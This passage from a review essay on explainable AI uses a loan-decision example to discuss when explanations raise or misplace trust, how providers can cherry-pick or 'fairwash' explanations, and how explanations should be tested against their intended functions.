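The near-equal ratings are less alarming than they look. Someone who knew an answer was wrong would often have given their own knowledge as the reason for the rating, so the first comparison leaves out many of the people who caught the error. Across all cases, right answers scored a little under 0.4 points higher than wrong ones. Fan and colleagues also measured stated trust rather than decisions. They didn't include wrong answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much trust the explanations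 added.

It is more informative about when people trust wrong answers. On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers much less than right ones (3.69 against 4.98), while on hard questions they trusted wrong answers slightly more. They also rated wrong answers higher than right ones in biology, medicine and health (5.10 against 4.76), but much lower in mathematics and logic (3.95 against 4.98). The most convincing explanations tended to sound like a neutral expert who cites studies and statistics. This roughly fits the verification hypothesis, because a reader can check a step in a logical argument but usually not a medical statistic.

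An explanation can have this effect without anyone intending harm. Martens and colleagues warn that a doctor might follow flawed advice because the explanation fits what she already believes, even though the model doesn't work the way the explanation describes.

### When more trust is useful

Raising trust serves the pragmatic function when people reject too much good advice. If the loan officer distrusts the system and rejects applicants it correctly recommends approving, an explanation that reassures him would help those applicants get loans. Raising trust helps most when the AI is better at the task than the person using it and its errors do little harm or someone else will catch them. A film recommendation meets these conditions fairly well, because a bad one usually does little harm.

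Extra trust works against the protective function when the officer is the last check on the system. He protects applicants only when he disagrees with it, and he will disagree less often if an explanation makes him generally more willing to agree. The loss may also fall mainly on one group. If most of the system's errors concern self-employed applicants, they lose the most when he stops looking for errors, while everyone else gets slightly better decisions.

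An explanation can serve both functions. Suppose it points the officer to an entry that he can compare with a bank statement. He still accepts right advice 90% of the time, but now rejects wrong advice 70% of the time. He gets 72 + 14 = 86 of the 100 decisions right, which is more than he or the AI would get right alone. He also has good reason to trust the advice he accepts, because he has checked some of the facts behind it.

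The lender couldn't find this explanation by asking its officers which one they trusted most. In the meal experiment, the people who trusted the AI most tended to miss more of its errors.

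## Can one explanation serve parties with opposed interests?

A lender and its loan officers both want to approve people who will repay, so the lender has good reason to give the officers the most useful explanations it can find. It has less reason to do so for applicants it has refused, because they might use the explanations in complaints.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg distinguish *cooperative* from *adversarial* settings. In a cooperative setting, the people who give and receive an explanation have the same goal, as when a developer debugs a model or a company works with doctors on a system that detects skin cancer. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Raidl, Bordt and colleagues (2022) give the example of a loan applicant, who wants as much money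 as possible at the lowest interest rate, and a bank, which wants to maximise its profit.

The same kind of system can belong to either setting. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou point out in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that a healthcare provider may want to promote expensive treatments and an insurer cheap ones, so either could have a reason to slant a medical explanation. A lender and an applicant also share some interests. If the missed payment on her record belongs to somebody else, the lender is turning away a good customer, and both would gain from a letter that exposed the mistake. But their interests conflict if the letter would expose discrimination.

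People often trust someone who explains things well, but Bordt and colleagues argue that this trust depends on a continuing relationship. Someone who keeps giving bad explanations loses the trust of people who can check those explanations. An applicant who deals with a lender once can do little to punish the lender for a misleading letter, and she usually can't test what the letter says.

### Three accurate explanations of one refusal

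The law requires explanations partly so that people can contest decisions or do better next time. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations computed after a decision can't serve these purposes when the provider and the recipient have opposed interests, because the provider has too much freedom to choose among possible explanations.

The loan formula shows how much freedom a lender can have. The refused applicant earns £30,000, has one missed payment, has lived at her address for two years and scores 5. An attribution compares her with someone, and the lender could choose any of these successful applicants:

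| Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Score | Her shortfall | What accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 3 | Missed payment |
| £50,000 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | Income |
| £30,000 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 3 | Years at address |

All three attributions are arithmetically correct, but she would probably react differently to each. If the lender blames the missed payment, she might check her record. If it blames her income, she might look for a better job. If it blames her time at the address, she might ask whether the rule is unfair to recent immigrants. A lender that feared this complaint would therefore choose one of the other comparisons.

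US credit law doesn't clearly prevent this. The CFPB's *Interp 9*, an official interpretation of the rule on refusal notices, requires explanations to name factors that the lender actually scored, and all three do. Which reasons count as principal depends on the comparison.

The lender could even present a slanted comparison as the fairest one. SHAP usually compares a person with a whole group, but the lender could compare the applicant only with people like her, which sounds reasonable. If all of those people have also missed one payment, the attribution for her missed payment is −3 × (1 − 1) = 0. Likewise, if a formula deducted points for being a woman, comparing women only with other women would give sex an attribution of 0. Using an artificial dataset with two groups, Bordt and colleagues showed that comparing a person with everyone instead of only her own group moved almost all of the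 attribution from one feature to another.

### Other choices the provider can make

Providers can also choose the explanation method, and different methods often disagree. Even with a single method, they can choose the settings. Goethals and colleagues add that some methods use random sampling and give a different explanation each time, so a provider can run them repeatedly until it gets one it likes.

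Counterfactual explanations give a provider a lot of room to choose which explanation to offer. Using German credit data and a common type of model, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Goethals and colleagues compared ten counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian dataset, and found that a provider could get any feature into the explanation by switching algorithms.

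The choice of model also affects the explanation. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on data about diabetes patients. The two models' predictions matched 94% of the time, but even when they matched, the SHAP explanations for a patient could differ considerably. In a test on the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another of similar accuracy. A lender could therefore pick whichever of two equally good models gives more convenient explanations, and an outsider would find it hard to object.

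These experiments show that providers have this freedom, but not how often they abuse it. Goethals and colleagues describe possible motives, such as avoiding liability, promoting the provider's beliefs and increasing profit, but illustrate them mostly with imagined cases.

### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, argue that the trend towards giving people advice they can act on has ethical downsides, including what they call *explanation hacking*. As Huang and Grote describe it, a decision-maker picks from the many available counterfactuals only those that serve its own interests. The name recalls p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that gives a statistically significant result. A hacked explanation can be true, just as a p-hacked result can be correctly calculated, but it misleads because the recipient doesn't know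 what the provider left out.

A provider can discriminate in this way even if its model is fair. Goethals and colleagues imagine a provider that gives easy advice to the people it wants as customers and hard advice to everyone else. Suppose two applicants have the same record and both score 5. The lender tells the applicant it prefers that two more years at his address and a £5,000 raise would be enough, and tells the other that she needs to earn £15,000 more. Both statements are true. An auditor who compared approval rates would find nothing wrong at first, because the formula treats the two applicants identically. The rates would diverge later if he qualified and she gave up.

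Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that explanations aim at understanding instead of recourse. Huang and Grote reply that this isn't enough for someone who wants to contest a decision. An explanation of the main reason for refusing a loan might not reveal that the applicant would have got it had she been of another race. The reply seems right about short explanations that give only one reason. An applicant who understood the whole model, including any use of race, could work out for herself whether being of another race would have changed the decision.

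### A fair-looking account of an unfair model

A provider can also give an explanation that is partly false. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) define the term as promoting the false impression that a model is fair, and show that a company could automate it. Their program takes an unfair model and searches for short lists of if–then rules that usually give the same answers as the model but treat two groups more equally. The company could then show an auditor these rules as an explanation of its model.

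They measured unfairness as the gap between groups in the proportion of people who get a particular prediction, such as a high income. The table shows the best rules they found on two datasets.

| Task | Gap in the original model | Gap in the rules | Cases where the two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting high incomes (gap by sex) | 13 percentage points | 5.8 | 90.8% |
| Predicting reoffending (gap by race) | 17 percentage points | 8.0 | 74.8% |

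On the income data, an auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the original model and the least important in the rules.

Explanations of single decisions were even easier to fake. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at women whom the income model had rejected and treated unfairly compared with similar people. For each woman, the program found rules that also rejected her but showed no gap between men and women with similar records.

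The rules for reoffending give a different answer from the model in a quarter of cases, so they are a fairly poor disguise. The rules for income would be harder to catch. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) later found that misleading explanations can also work for people outside the group the provider built them for, and can transfer to other models. They concluded that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice.

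But an auditor who has the original decisions and knows each person's sex can calculate the 13-point gap directly, without having to detect the fake. Fairwashing is most dangerous to people who see only the explanation, as applicants usually do.

### When a fuller explanation does harm

Lenders also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. If the successful applicants in the first table were real customers, telling the refused applicant about them could reveal their incomes and missed payments. Comparing her with the average of a large group would largely avoid this, but the average might hide the comparison she needs. Counterfactuals can also leak sensitive information, which is one reason Huang and Grote would limit the number of questions people can ask. Protecting the privacy of people in the data therefore makes it harder for an applicant to find evidence, and Huang and Grote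 think the right balance depends on what is at stake.

Explanations can also reveal trade secrets. A competitor could pose as a series of loan applicants and use the explanations it receives to copy the lender's scoring formula. When a lender claims secrecy, a regulator or court now decides under EU law how much an applicant may see, but that doesn't protect the lender if its ordinary letters to applicants already reveal the formula.

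People can also use explanations to game a rule. An applicant who learns that years at an address count might keep using her parents' address after moving out. Her score would rise by a point a year, even though she was no more likely to repay. If enough people did this, the lender would lose money and might raise its interest rates for everyone, including honest borrowers.

People can respond to a rule without gaming it. Someone who learns that missed payments count and sets up automatic payments has probably become a better borrower. Gaming is a bigger problem when an input is only a proxy for what the lender cares about, but proxies are also the inputs that outsiders most need to examine for discrimination.

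### What the remedies cost

The main remedies take the choice of explanation away from the lender, or make the choice matter less.

| Remedy | Function it preserves best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the method and comparison in advance | Epistemic | Explanations can't adapt to the person |
| Let the applicant choose the comparison | Protective, for her own case | Answers leak information, and she has to know what to ask |
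| Let an independent body choose | Normative | Agreement takes time |
| Give auditors direct access | Protective, for groups | Skilled staff, and a risk to secrets |
| Use a simple model and publish it | Epistemic and pragmatic | Gaming and copying |

*Fixing the method in advance* is like registering the planned analysis of a medical trial before the trial starts. The lender would commit to a method, its settings and a comparison group before it saw any applications. It could not then choose a convenient explanation for each person, or give two applicants with the same record different advice. Goethals and colleagues suggest that regulators start by making providers disclose their method and settings. However, a lender could still commit to a rule that always suits it, such as comparing people only with others who have missed the same number of payments.

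A dishonest lender could also make decisions with one model and explain a different one. To prevent this, *ExpProof* (2025) has the lender commit to a single model and attach a cryptographic *zero-knowledge proof* to each explanation. Others can then confirm that the lender ran the agreed method correctly without seeing the model. This protects trade secrets, but somebody still has to choose a good method, and the proof can't show that the applicant's record is correct.

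The applicant is the obvious person to choose the comparison if she wants to contest the decision. She could ask why she did worse than someone who had lived at one address for five years. She can be selective too, since that comparison makes her address look like the only reason for the refusal. This seems acceptable if her complaint only triggers a review, in which the lender can reply with other comparisons. A lender's selective letter is more harmful because she may never find out that there was something to challenge.

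*An independent body* could instead require every lender to use the same comparison, for example with applicants who only just qualified. Reasons would then mean the same thing at every lender, which would help the public judge lending practices. Goethals and colleagues want governments to set such standards and the people affected to have a say in them, since no method is likely to be best for every purpose. They expect agreement to take time. A standard comparison could also miss the one fact that matters to a particular applicant.

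Bordt and colleagues put more hope in direct access for auditors. They argue that an auditor who can submit test cases to a model should ignore the lender's explanations and check the model's decisions for discrimination, using data she has chosen. If she can also see the code and training data, she can run more powerful tests, but these take a lot of staff. Even then, she couldn't easily show that the lender should have picked a different model from several equally accurate ones.

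Two other papers give mixed evidence on whether explanations are useless to such an auditor. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) supports Bordt and colleagues by proving that an auditor may need an enormous number of queries just to check whether explanations are consistent with a model's decisions, particularly if the model has many inputs. But *XAudit* (2022) reports experiments in which explanations significantly reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, though the theoretical worst cases were much less encouraging.

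The two results are compatible, because *XAudit* leaves the problem of incorrect explanations to future research. Explanations can save an auditor work if she has reason to believe them, which a cryptographic proof might give her. Bordt and colleagues therefore go too far in calling explanations useless once an auditor can query the model. Their advice is sensible when the auditor can't verify what the lender tells her. In either case, applicants would still need a way to check their own records, because audits rarely catch individual mistakes.

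*Simple models* should leave providers less room to choose between explanations, and both Bordt and colleagues and Goethals and colleagues suggest considering them where the stakes are high. But a simple model isn't enough by itself. The loan formula has only three inputs, and the lender could still give three different explanations because the applicant couldn't see the formula. If the lender published it, the applicant could make every comparison herself, and the lender's choice of explanation would matter much less. Publication would make the formula easier to copy and game, though the lender could limit gaming by asking for proof of income and address, which would add to the cost of each application.

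## Choosing and testing explanations by their function

An honest lender still has to decide what to tell the people it refuses. It could start with a method, by computing SHAP values, putting the largest ones in a letter and asking a few readers whether the letter is clear. If it starts instead with a function, such as helping applicants catch errors in their records, it first needs a test. For example, it could plant errors in practice records and count how many people find them. It can then compare different letters, and may discover that a copy of the record with a space for corrections works better than any feature attribution.

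The lender should also ask whether it needs an explanation. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that an explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if a problem is so well studied that people trust the system anyway, as with aircraft collision avoidance. Explanations are useful when nobody can fully specify what a system should do. For example, the lender can't list every kind of unfairness in advance, so someone has to look at how its model decides.

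### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations into three levels, from the most realistic to the cheapest:

- *Application-grounded* tests have the intended users do the real task or part of it. For a system that gives homework hints, the test is whether students later score better. Researchers should also compare the system's explanations with ones that people write for the same task.
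- *Human-grounded* tests have ordinary people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting a model's output, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different.
- *Functionally grounded* tests involve no people. Researchers compute something that stands in for quality, such as the number of rules in an explanation. Despite their name, these tests are the furthest from what an explanation is for.

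An application-grounded test of the letter about errors would use real applicants and their own records. A human-grounded test would use volunteers and invented records, and a functionally grounded test might only check that the letter lists every entry that affected the decision.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend functionally grounded tests, which don't involve people, mainly when experiments with people have already validated the type of explanation, but also when a method is immature or when testing it on people would be unethical. They add that a test should match the claim. Researchers who claim only to have found a way to shorten rule lists can measure the length, but if they claim that the lists help doctors, they need to test the lists with doctors or use a closely related task.

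A realistic test can still use the wrong task. If a lender found that real applicants had learned to predict its other decisions, it wouldn't know whether they could spot a mistake in their own records.

### What people want in different situations

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 XAI experts and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate, from 1 to 5, how important 12 qualities of an explanation are for several uses. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as loan decisions or medical diagnosis, while the online workers all considered a system that helps people invest. The table gives some of the average ratings for both groups combined.

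| Quality of the explanation | Judging what the AI can do | Deciding with its advice | Learning about the subject | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Complete | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.03 | 4.28 |
| Consistent for similar cases | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.27 | 3.97 |

Participants valued faithfulness most overall, but they seemed willing to give up some of it for an explanation that quickly showed them what a system could do. For an audit, they cared much more about completeness than ease. They also consistently wanted explanations to state their limits and show how certain the AI's output was, which Liao and colleagues say current methods rarely do.

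Experts weren't always a good guide to what users wanted. When the purpose was to adjust how a system used their data, the online workers rated personalised explanations at 4.09, while the experts rated them at 2.94. The experts' ratings did not differ significantly between types of application, but with only about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a difference.

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A designer would score a method on each quality, multiply each score by that quality's rated importance for the intended use, and add the results. This is a reasonable way to make a shortlist, but the weights are opinions, and people may be wrong about what helps them. The survey also didn't cover contesting a decision, so it has no weights for an applicant who wants a refusal overturned.

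### Measuring what explanations do to people

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) distinguish several easily confused measures in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. Independent researchers judge an explanation's *goodness* by going through a checklist without using the system, while users who have worked with the system judge how *satisfying* the explanation is.

To check their satisfaction scale, Hoffman and colleagues had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Because the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and mistakes, the check doesn't show whether the scale distinguishes a faithful explanation from a well-written false one.

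A user's *mental model* is their understanding of the system. Researchers can assess it by asking people to predict what the system will do and say why, find mistakes in an explanation, or draw a diagram of how the system works. They can also compare a user's account with an expert's. If an expert describes the loan formula in six statements and an applicant's account includes three of them, the applicant's account is 50% complete.

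Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one of these methods because the results may not agree. They cite one study in which better diagrams weren't associated with better predictions, and another in which people could control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

They want researchers to measure *trust* repeatedly, since a loan officer might start out sceptical, become confident, and then lose confidence after the system makes one strange mistake. To measure *performance*, they suggest counting how many practice cases people need to reach a set standard, and comparing that with the number needed when the system's explanations are partly disabled.

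Hoffman and colleagues also hypothesise that good, satisfying explanations improve people's mental models, which then lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Several experiments described earlier count against this. For example, people who practised choosing when to claim their pension were just as satisfied with empty explanations as with informative ones, but learned less from the empty ones. A lender therefore can't assume that people who are satisfied with an explanation also understand the system better, trust it appropriately or perform better.

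### What researchers actually test

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing, while 58% included some quantitative evaluation. User studies appeared in 22% of the papers, and 23% of those studies involved experts in the field where people would use the method, which is about 16 of the 312 papers. Fewer papers relied on examples alone over time, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

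Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Of the 18,254 XAI papers they found in a large database, 253 used terms that suggested tests with people. They excluded 16 as off topic and read the other 237, of which 128 (0.7% of the original total) reported some kind of study with people.

This figure is probably too low. Suh and colleagues searched only titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not "user study". They point out that even if the true figure were ten times higher, it would still be only 7%. Nauta and colleagues' 22% is a better estimate for new methods at leading conferences, because they read the papers themselves, but it may not hold for the rest of the field.

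Suh and colleagues also found that many of the 128 studies were weak. Some used only a yes-or-no question about whether people thought a method was explainable. Others compared the method's explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical or logical errors. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several tested only two or three experts. More studies like these would raise the percentage but provide little evidence about whether explanations work.

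### Promoted for one purpose, tested for another

Of the papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, 73 measured only one quality of their explanations, often *coherence*, or how well an explanation agrees with what people already know or believe. Coherence can be a poor test of an explanation method meant to find faults.

One classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. If researchers scored its explanations for coherence, by how well they matched an expert's outline of the wolf, an explanation that revealed the fault by highlighting the snow would score worse than one that hid it by highlighting the animal. A developer who chose a debugging method by its coherence score could therefore end up with the worse method.

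Similarly, in medicine, Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) argue in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* that evaluations miss what matters if they equate trust with satisfaction or plausibility. They add that doctors need causal detail to justify a treatment, while patients need an account in everyday language that connects their symptoms to causes. Averaging the satisfaction of both groups could hide that an explanation was useless to one of them.

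Researchers have good reasons to measure faithfulness by computer instead of with user studies. Nauta and colleagues report the concern that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that reflect the model. Small changes to a method's settings can also produce thousands of explanations, far more than people could assess. But a high faithfulness score doesn't show that applicants can use an explanation to get a loan. Researchers who can't test that should make a narrower claim, such as that their method finds counterfactuals with fewer changes.

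### A test for each function

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 papers, describes a common division between measures of an explanation's own qualities and measures of its effects. The tests in the table below measure effects. Most of the substitutes measure the explanation itself or someone's first reaction to it.

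| Function | Who receives the explanation | Suitable content | Test that bears on the function | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | A developer or internal critic | How the inputs combine, and where the account stops being accurate | Can they predict the model's output in new and unusual cases? | They say they understand it |
| Pragmatic | An applicant who wants to reapply | Changes she could make, with their side effects | Do people who follow the advice get a loan? | The advice changes few inputs |
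| Protective | An applicant whose record may be wrong | The entries that counted, and how to dispute them | How many planted errors do people find and get corrected? | Few people complain |
| Psychological | An applicant who wants to make sense of the refusal | The true reason, in considerate language | Does the refusal still trouble her months later, even when she knows all the facts? | She is satisfied just after reading the letter |
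| Normative | A regulator, a citizen or an applicant who objects to a rule | The case for using each input, and the evidence against it | Can reviewers tell defensible rules from planted bad ones? | The explanation is faithful to the model |

Some of the substitute measures are especially misleading because they can improve when an explanation gets worse. For example, the number of complaints will fall if applicants can no longer tell that they have something to complain about.

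The normative test is the hardest to design because people disagree about which rules are defensible. Researchers could plant a rule that almost nobody would defend, such as penalising people who drive red sports cars, and check whether reviewers reject it. This would show whether a justification helps people recognise an indefensible rule, but not whether years at an address should count, which requires argument as well as experiment.

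### A plan for the lender

Advice for the refused applicant's next application should leave out the missed payment, which she can't undo, but a letter meant to expose errors has to include it. Neither would tell her why the lender counts years at an address. The lender therefore needs several explanations:

- *A refusal letter* should give the reasons that counted most, using a comparison that the lender chose before it saw her application. It should show the three entries from her record next to the reasons and say how to correct them.
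- *An advice sheet* should list several routes to a loan, warn her that moving would reset her years at the address to zero, and say how long the lender will honour the advice.
- *Loan officers* should see which entries they need to check against documents such as bank statements.
- *Developers and internal critics* should have the formula itself, together with figures on how well it predicts repayment for different groups.
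- *A public statement* should defend the use of each input and report the evidence on both sides.

The lender could keep the letter to one page and put the rest online, since too much detail can stop people from noticing what matters. The letter should also name someone the applicant can talk to, who can explain the refusal sympathetically and answer questions the letter doesn't cover.

Some of the most useful measures aren't explanations. The lender could ask applicants to confirm their records before it scores them, give a reviewer the power to reverse a refusal, and have auditors compare approval rates between groups. It could also stop using years at an address as an input, which might be easier than defending its use if the default rate would rise only from 4.0% to 4.1%.

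The lender should test its explanations with these safeguards in place. Suppose the letter alone would help applicants find 40 out of 100 planted errors. If applicants have already caught 90 of the errors by checking their records in advance, a letter that finds 40% of the remaining ten adds only four. It may add fewer, because applicants have already missed those errors once. The letter might still be worth sending for other purposes, and the law requires the lender to give its reasons anyway, but the lender would know to spend any further money on something else.

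### Frameworks for several functions at once

Recent frameworks try to help designers with this kind of planning. *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2025) proposes TAXAL, a framework for explaining language models, including those that plan and act on their own. Its three dimensions are *cognitive* (the user understands), *functional* (the explanation is useful in practice) and *causal* (the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning). A designer identifies who the explanation is for, picks the relevant dimension, chooses a method, balances the trade-offs, and then tests and revises the explanation where people will use it.

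TAXAL rightly treats usefulness and faithfulness as separate requirements. But Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues match the cognitive dimension with plausibility. A designer who tested only plausibility could approve an explanation that people found convincing but misunderstood. The paper recommends better tests elsewhere, such as whether people can predict the model's behaviour after reading an explanation. None of the three dimensions covers whether a decision is justified, although the framework is also meant to help people contest decisions and hold institutions accountable.

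The who-what-how framework from Dhar and colleagues has designers work out who needs an explanation, what to explain and how to deliver it. It records how much each group knows about the technology and the subject, which would help the lender write for loan officers and developers. It is less helpful for applicants because it treats them as one group, whether they want to contest a refusal or only understand it.

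Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé (2025), in *How should an explanation be?*, connect five technical qualities of explanations with five legal ones, and link these to requirements such as those in the EU AI Act. One of the technical qualities, *homogeneity*, means that explanations are equally faithful for different groups. Suppose a surrogate model agrees with the lender's real system in 95% of cases. If recent immigrants are 10% of applicants, the surrogate could agree with the system in 97% of cases for everyone else but only 77% for recent immigrants. The high average would hide the fact that the people most likely to need protection get the least faithful explanations.

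A lender can use the work of Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues to identify which technical measurements bear on a legal duty, but they say an explanation can be fully evaluated only in the setting where people will use it. Good scores on all five technical qualities therefore wouldn't show that applicants could contest a decision.

Support for these frameworks is mostly conceptual. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues apply TAXAL to cases in law, education, healthcare and public services, and acknowledge that validation is still a challenge. Dhar and colleagues work through an imagined case, and the legal mapping rests on an analysis of laws and earlier research. Such examples show that designers can use a framework, but not that it helps anyone understand more, recover from more errors or get fairer treatment. The five functions and the table above have the same limitation.

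### A trial of the classification itself

To find out whether sorting explanations by function helps, researchers would have to compare designers as well as explanations. They could give 80 design teams the same loan model, budget and deadline, and assign them at random to four groups of 20. The first group would get an ordinary brief to explain refusals to applicants. The second would get guidance organised by stakeholder, the third would get the table of functions and tests, and the fourth would get only the list of tests.

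Researchers who didn't know which group a team belonged to would then give each team's explanations to 30 people playing refused applicants, or 2,400 people in all. Some would have an error in their record, and some would have to move house before reapplying. The researchers would count the errors people found, the complaints they made about correct entries, and the loans they got on their next application. They should compare the averages for each team rather than treat the 2,400 results as independent, because everyone who read the same letter would be affected by the same flaws.

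If the teams with the table did better than those with the ordinary brief or the stakeholder guidance, the table would have proved useful. But they might have done better only because it told them what the researchers would measure. If the teams with the list of tests did just as well, designers could use the tests without the five labels.

People playing a role have little at stake, so a real lender should repeat the comparison using the most successful designs. It could randomly send each refused applicant one of two packages, both meeting its legal duties. It could then count how many people in each group corrected their records, had a refusal reversed or qualified for a loan over the next two years.
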